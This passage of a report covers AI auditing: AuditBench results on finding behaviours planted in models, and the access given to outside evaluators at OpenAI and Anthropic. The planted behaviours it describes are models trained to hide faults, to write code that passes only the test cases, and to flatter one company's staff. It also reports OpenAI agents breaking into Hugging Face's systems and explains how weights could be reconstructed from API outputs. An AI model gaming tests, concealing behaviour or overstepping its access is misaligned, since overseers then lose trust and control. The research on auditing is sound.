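| Shifting the activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools did not beat the best black-box ones. Two altered the model's activations, and three translated them into a readable form. On the easiest models to audit, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models taught with example conversations and with the same weaker training, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the tools were on average worse than chat alone.

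Sheshadri and colleagues attribute part of this to how the agent used its tools. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on those. One secret habit was writing code that handles only the test cases. A tool that reads activations gave a useful clue by pointing to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about coding. A more capable agent might have followed up the clue.

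AuditBench therefore doesn't refute Casper and colleagues. An auditor with the weights can still use every black-box tool, but may do worse in practice than with black-box access alone if the extra tools produce noise that the auditor can't recognise as noise.

The three best black-box tools also need more access than an ordinary chatbot offers. Two require control over the chat template, and the third requires permission to write the start of the model's answer. The row for chat alone better describes the situation of an auditor who can only exchange messages with a chatbot.

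In one case, the agent in effect inferred who appeared in the fine-tuning data without seeing it. Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When the agent had these models write the user's messages, they invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the models treated staff of different AI companies. With this tool, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on one trained on conversations. Both models had the weaker training against confessing. The result is rather surprising for the conversation model, because the training that planted the behaviour computed its loss only on the assistant's messages.

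The success rates also overstate the agent's ability, because it could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. An auditor who accused a developer of ten things to be right about one would lose credibility. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. The success rate also varied widely with how the behaviours were planted. Averaged over the tools, it was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points. An auditor can't know which group a real model resembles.

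None of the 12 tools searched the training data or compared the model with the version of Llama it came from, although comparing versions is one of the more promising ways to learn about fine-tuning data. The benchmark is also about finding out what a model does, but the auditor of the pharmacy's chatbot already knows that and wants to know why.

### Access without handing over the model or the corpus

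Developers object to giving auditors more access mainly because their weights and data are trade secrets, and a leak could also help people misuse the model. Casper and colleagues describe several arrangements in which the auditor uses the real model or corpus without taking a copy.

A research API could run white-box procedures on the developer's servers and return only the results. If a chatbot gave a wrong dose, for example, the auditor could submit its answer and the text of a leaflet that might have influenced it. The server would compute the gradient for each and return a single number, the influence score. It could estimate the curvature correction from the real training data, so the auditor wouldn't need a proxy model or a proxy corpus for that step. The score would still not show that the leaflet was in the training data.

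The developer has to be careful about what such an API returns. Casper and colleagues warn that the products of weights and activations may allow someone to reconstruct the weights. A layer with two inputs shows why. Let

W = [2 5; 3 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The activations (1, 0) produce the output (2, 3), which is the first column of W, and (0, 1) produces (5, 1), the second. An auditor can't usually choose the activations, but anyone who knows enough different activations and the matching outputs can solve for the weights. A layer with 4,096 inputs needs 4,096 independent examples, which an automated program could collect quickly. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a particular request.

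They also describe an API that first gives the auditor mock versions of the model and the data. The auditor has complete access to these while developing the evaluation, then submits it for the developer to run on the real ones. A fully open model such as Olmo 3 could serve as the mock version. The auditor could write a program that counts the documents stating the old dose at each stage of training, test it on Olmo 3's training data, and have the developer run it on its own.

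For questions about training data, a search of this kind would help more than most white-box tools. Suppose the program found the old dose in 300 pre-training documents and in none of the fine-tuning examples. If the search was complete, that would settle the question of membership. It would also answer much of the question about composition. The auditor still couldn't conclude that the 300 documents caused the error, but would know which documents to leave out of a retraining experiment.

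A search also needs limits, since someone with unlimited queries who sees the matching passages could gradually copy the corpus. Counts and short extracts would reveal less. The auditor has to trust that the developer searched everything, but can partly check this using text the chatbot recites. If the chatbot recites a long passage and the search finds nothing like it, even allowing for small differences in wording, the index is probably incomplete.

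The most flexible arrangement is a secure room at the developer's offices, where auditors work with the real system on the developer's machines. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. They note that the developer's employees may be a greater risk than auditors for some kinds of leak, because competitors regularly recruit them. Non-disclosure agreements could bind auditors as they bind staff, though it is unclear whether a developer could enforce them as effectively without outside legal rules. Financial auditing has such rules, including requirements to avoid conflicts of interest.

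### What outside evaluators receive in late 2026

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described outsiders' access to source code and training data as highly limited and at the developer's discretion. The same month, Charnock and colleagues wrote that evaluators often couldn't verify the information they received about a model.

Pressure for more access grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look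 independent at all* (2026).

In September, Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo Research, which tests models for safety risks, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

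Anthropic went further than OpenAI in putting this into practice. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic said it had begun to give employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

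That list of exclusions does not include training data, but there is no explicit right to search them either. If a company trains on conversations with its customers, a ban on customer data could also block access to part of the fine-tuning data. Other evaluators at Anthropic get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of the company's risk reports and needs approval to publish.

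OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors receive some of the resources its researchers use, including training and evaluation data, saved checkpoints, and source code. Each evaluator's access depends on its task. The table draws on the terms that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

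| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task | Access to training data or records |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | "Relevant" training data, selected checkpoints and records of changes to training |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints to sample from, and the outputs that models generated in that run |
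| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs |
| Goodfire, which studies the internals of models | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Not specified in the quoted terms |

Apollo's task comes closest to training data attribution. One claim it will assess is that training did not give the model an incentive to subvert oversight. This claim is about where a behaviour came from, and Apollo will have checkpoints, data and records to investigate it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people will work on the pilot for four months. METR's access is also useful for tracing a behaviour's origin, because in reinforcement learning the model's own outputs are part of the training data.

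These terms give evaluators less access than an employee could have. Transluce says its six-week pilot is not comparable to employee-level access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further requests. Apollo may have substantive conversations only with approved staff unless it involves OpenAI first, and none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages, according to critics quoted by Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property, which could easily include a data mixture. None of these terms gives evaluators the right to search the whole pre-training corpus.

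Evaluators may also see evidence they can't publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. If an evaluator traced a behaviour to particular training documents, readers might similarly have to accept the conclusion without seeing the documents.

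All of this access is voluntary, and the companies choose their evaluators, so someone investigating the pharmacy's chatbot can't demand it. A regulator with legal powers could ask the supplier for its fine-tuning answers. If the supplier built the chatbot on another company's closed model, it probably never had the pre-training data.
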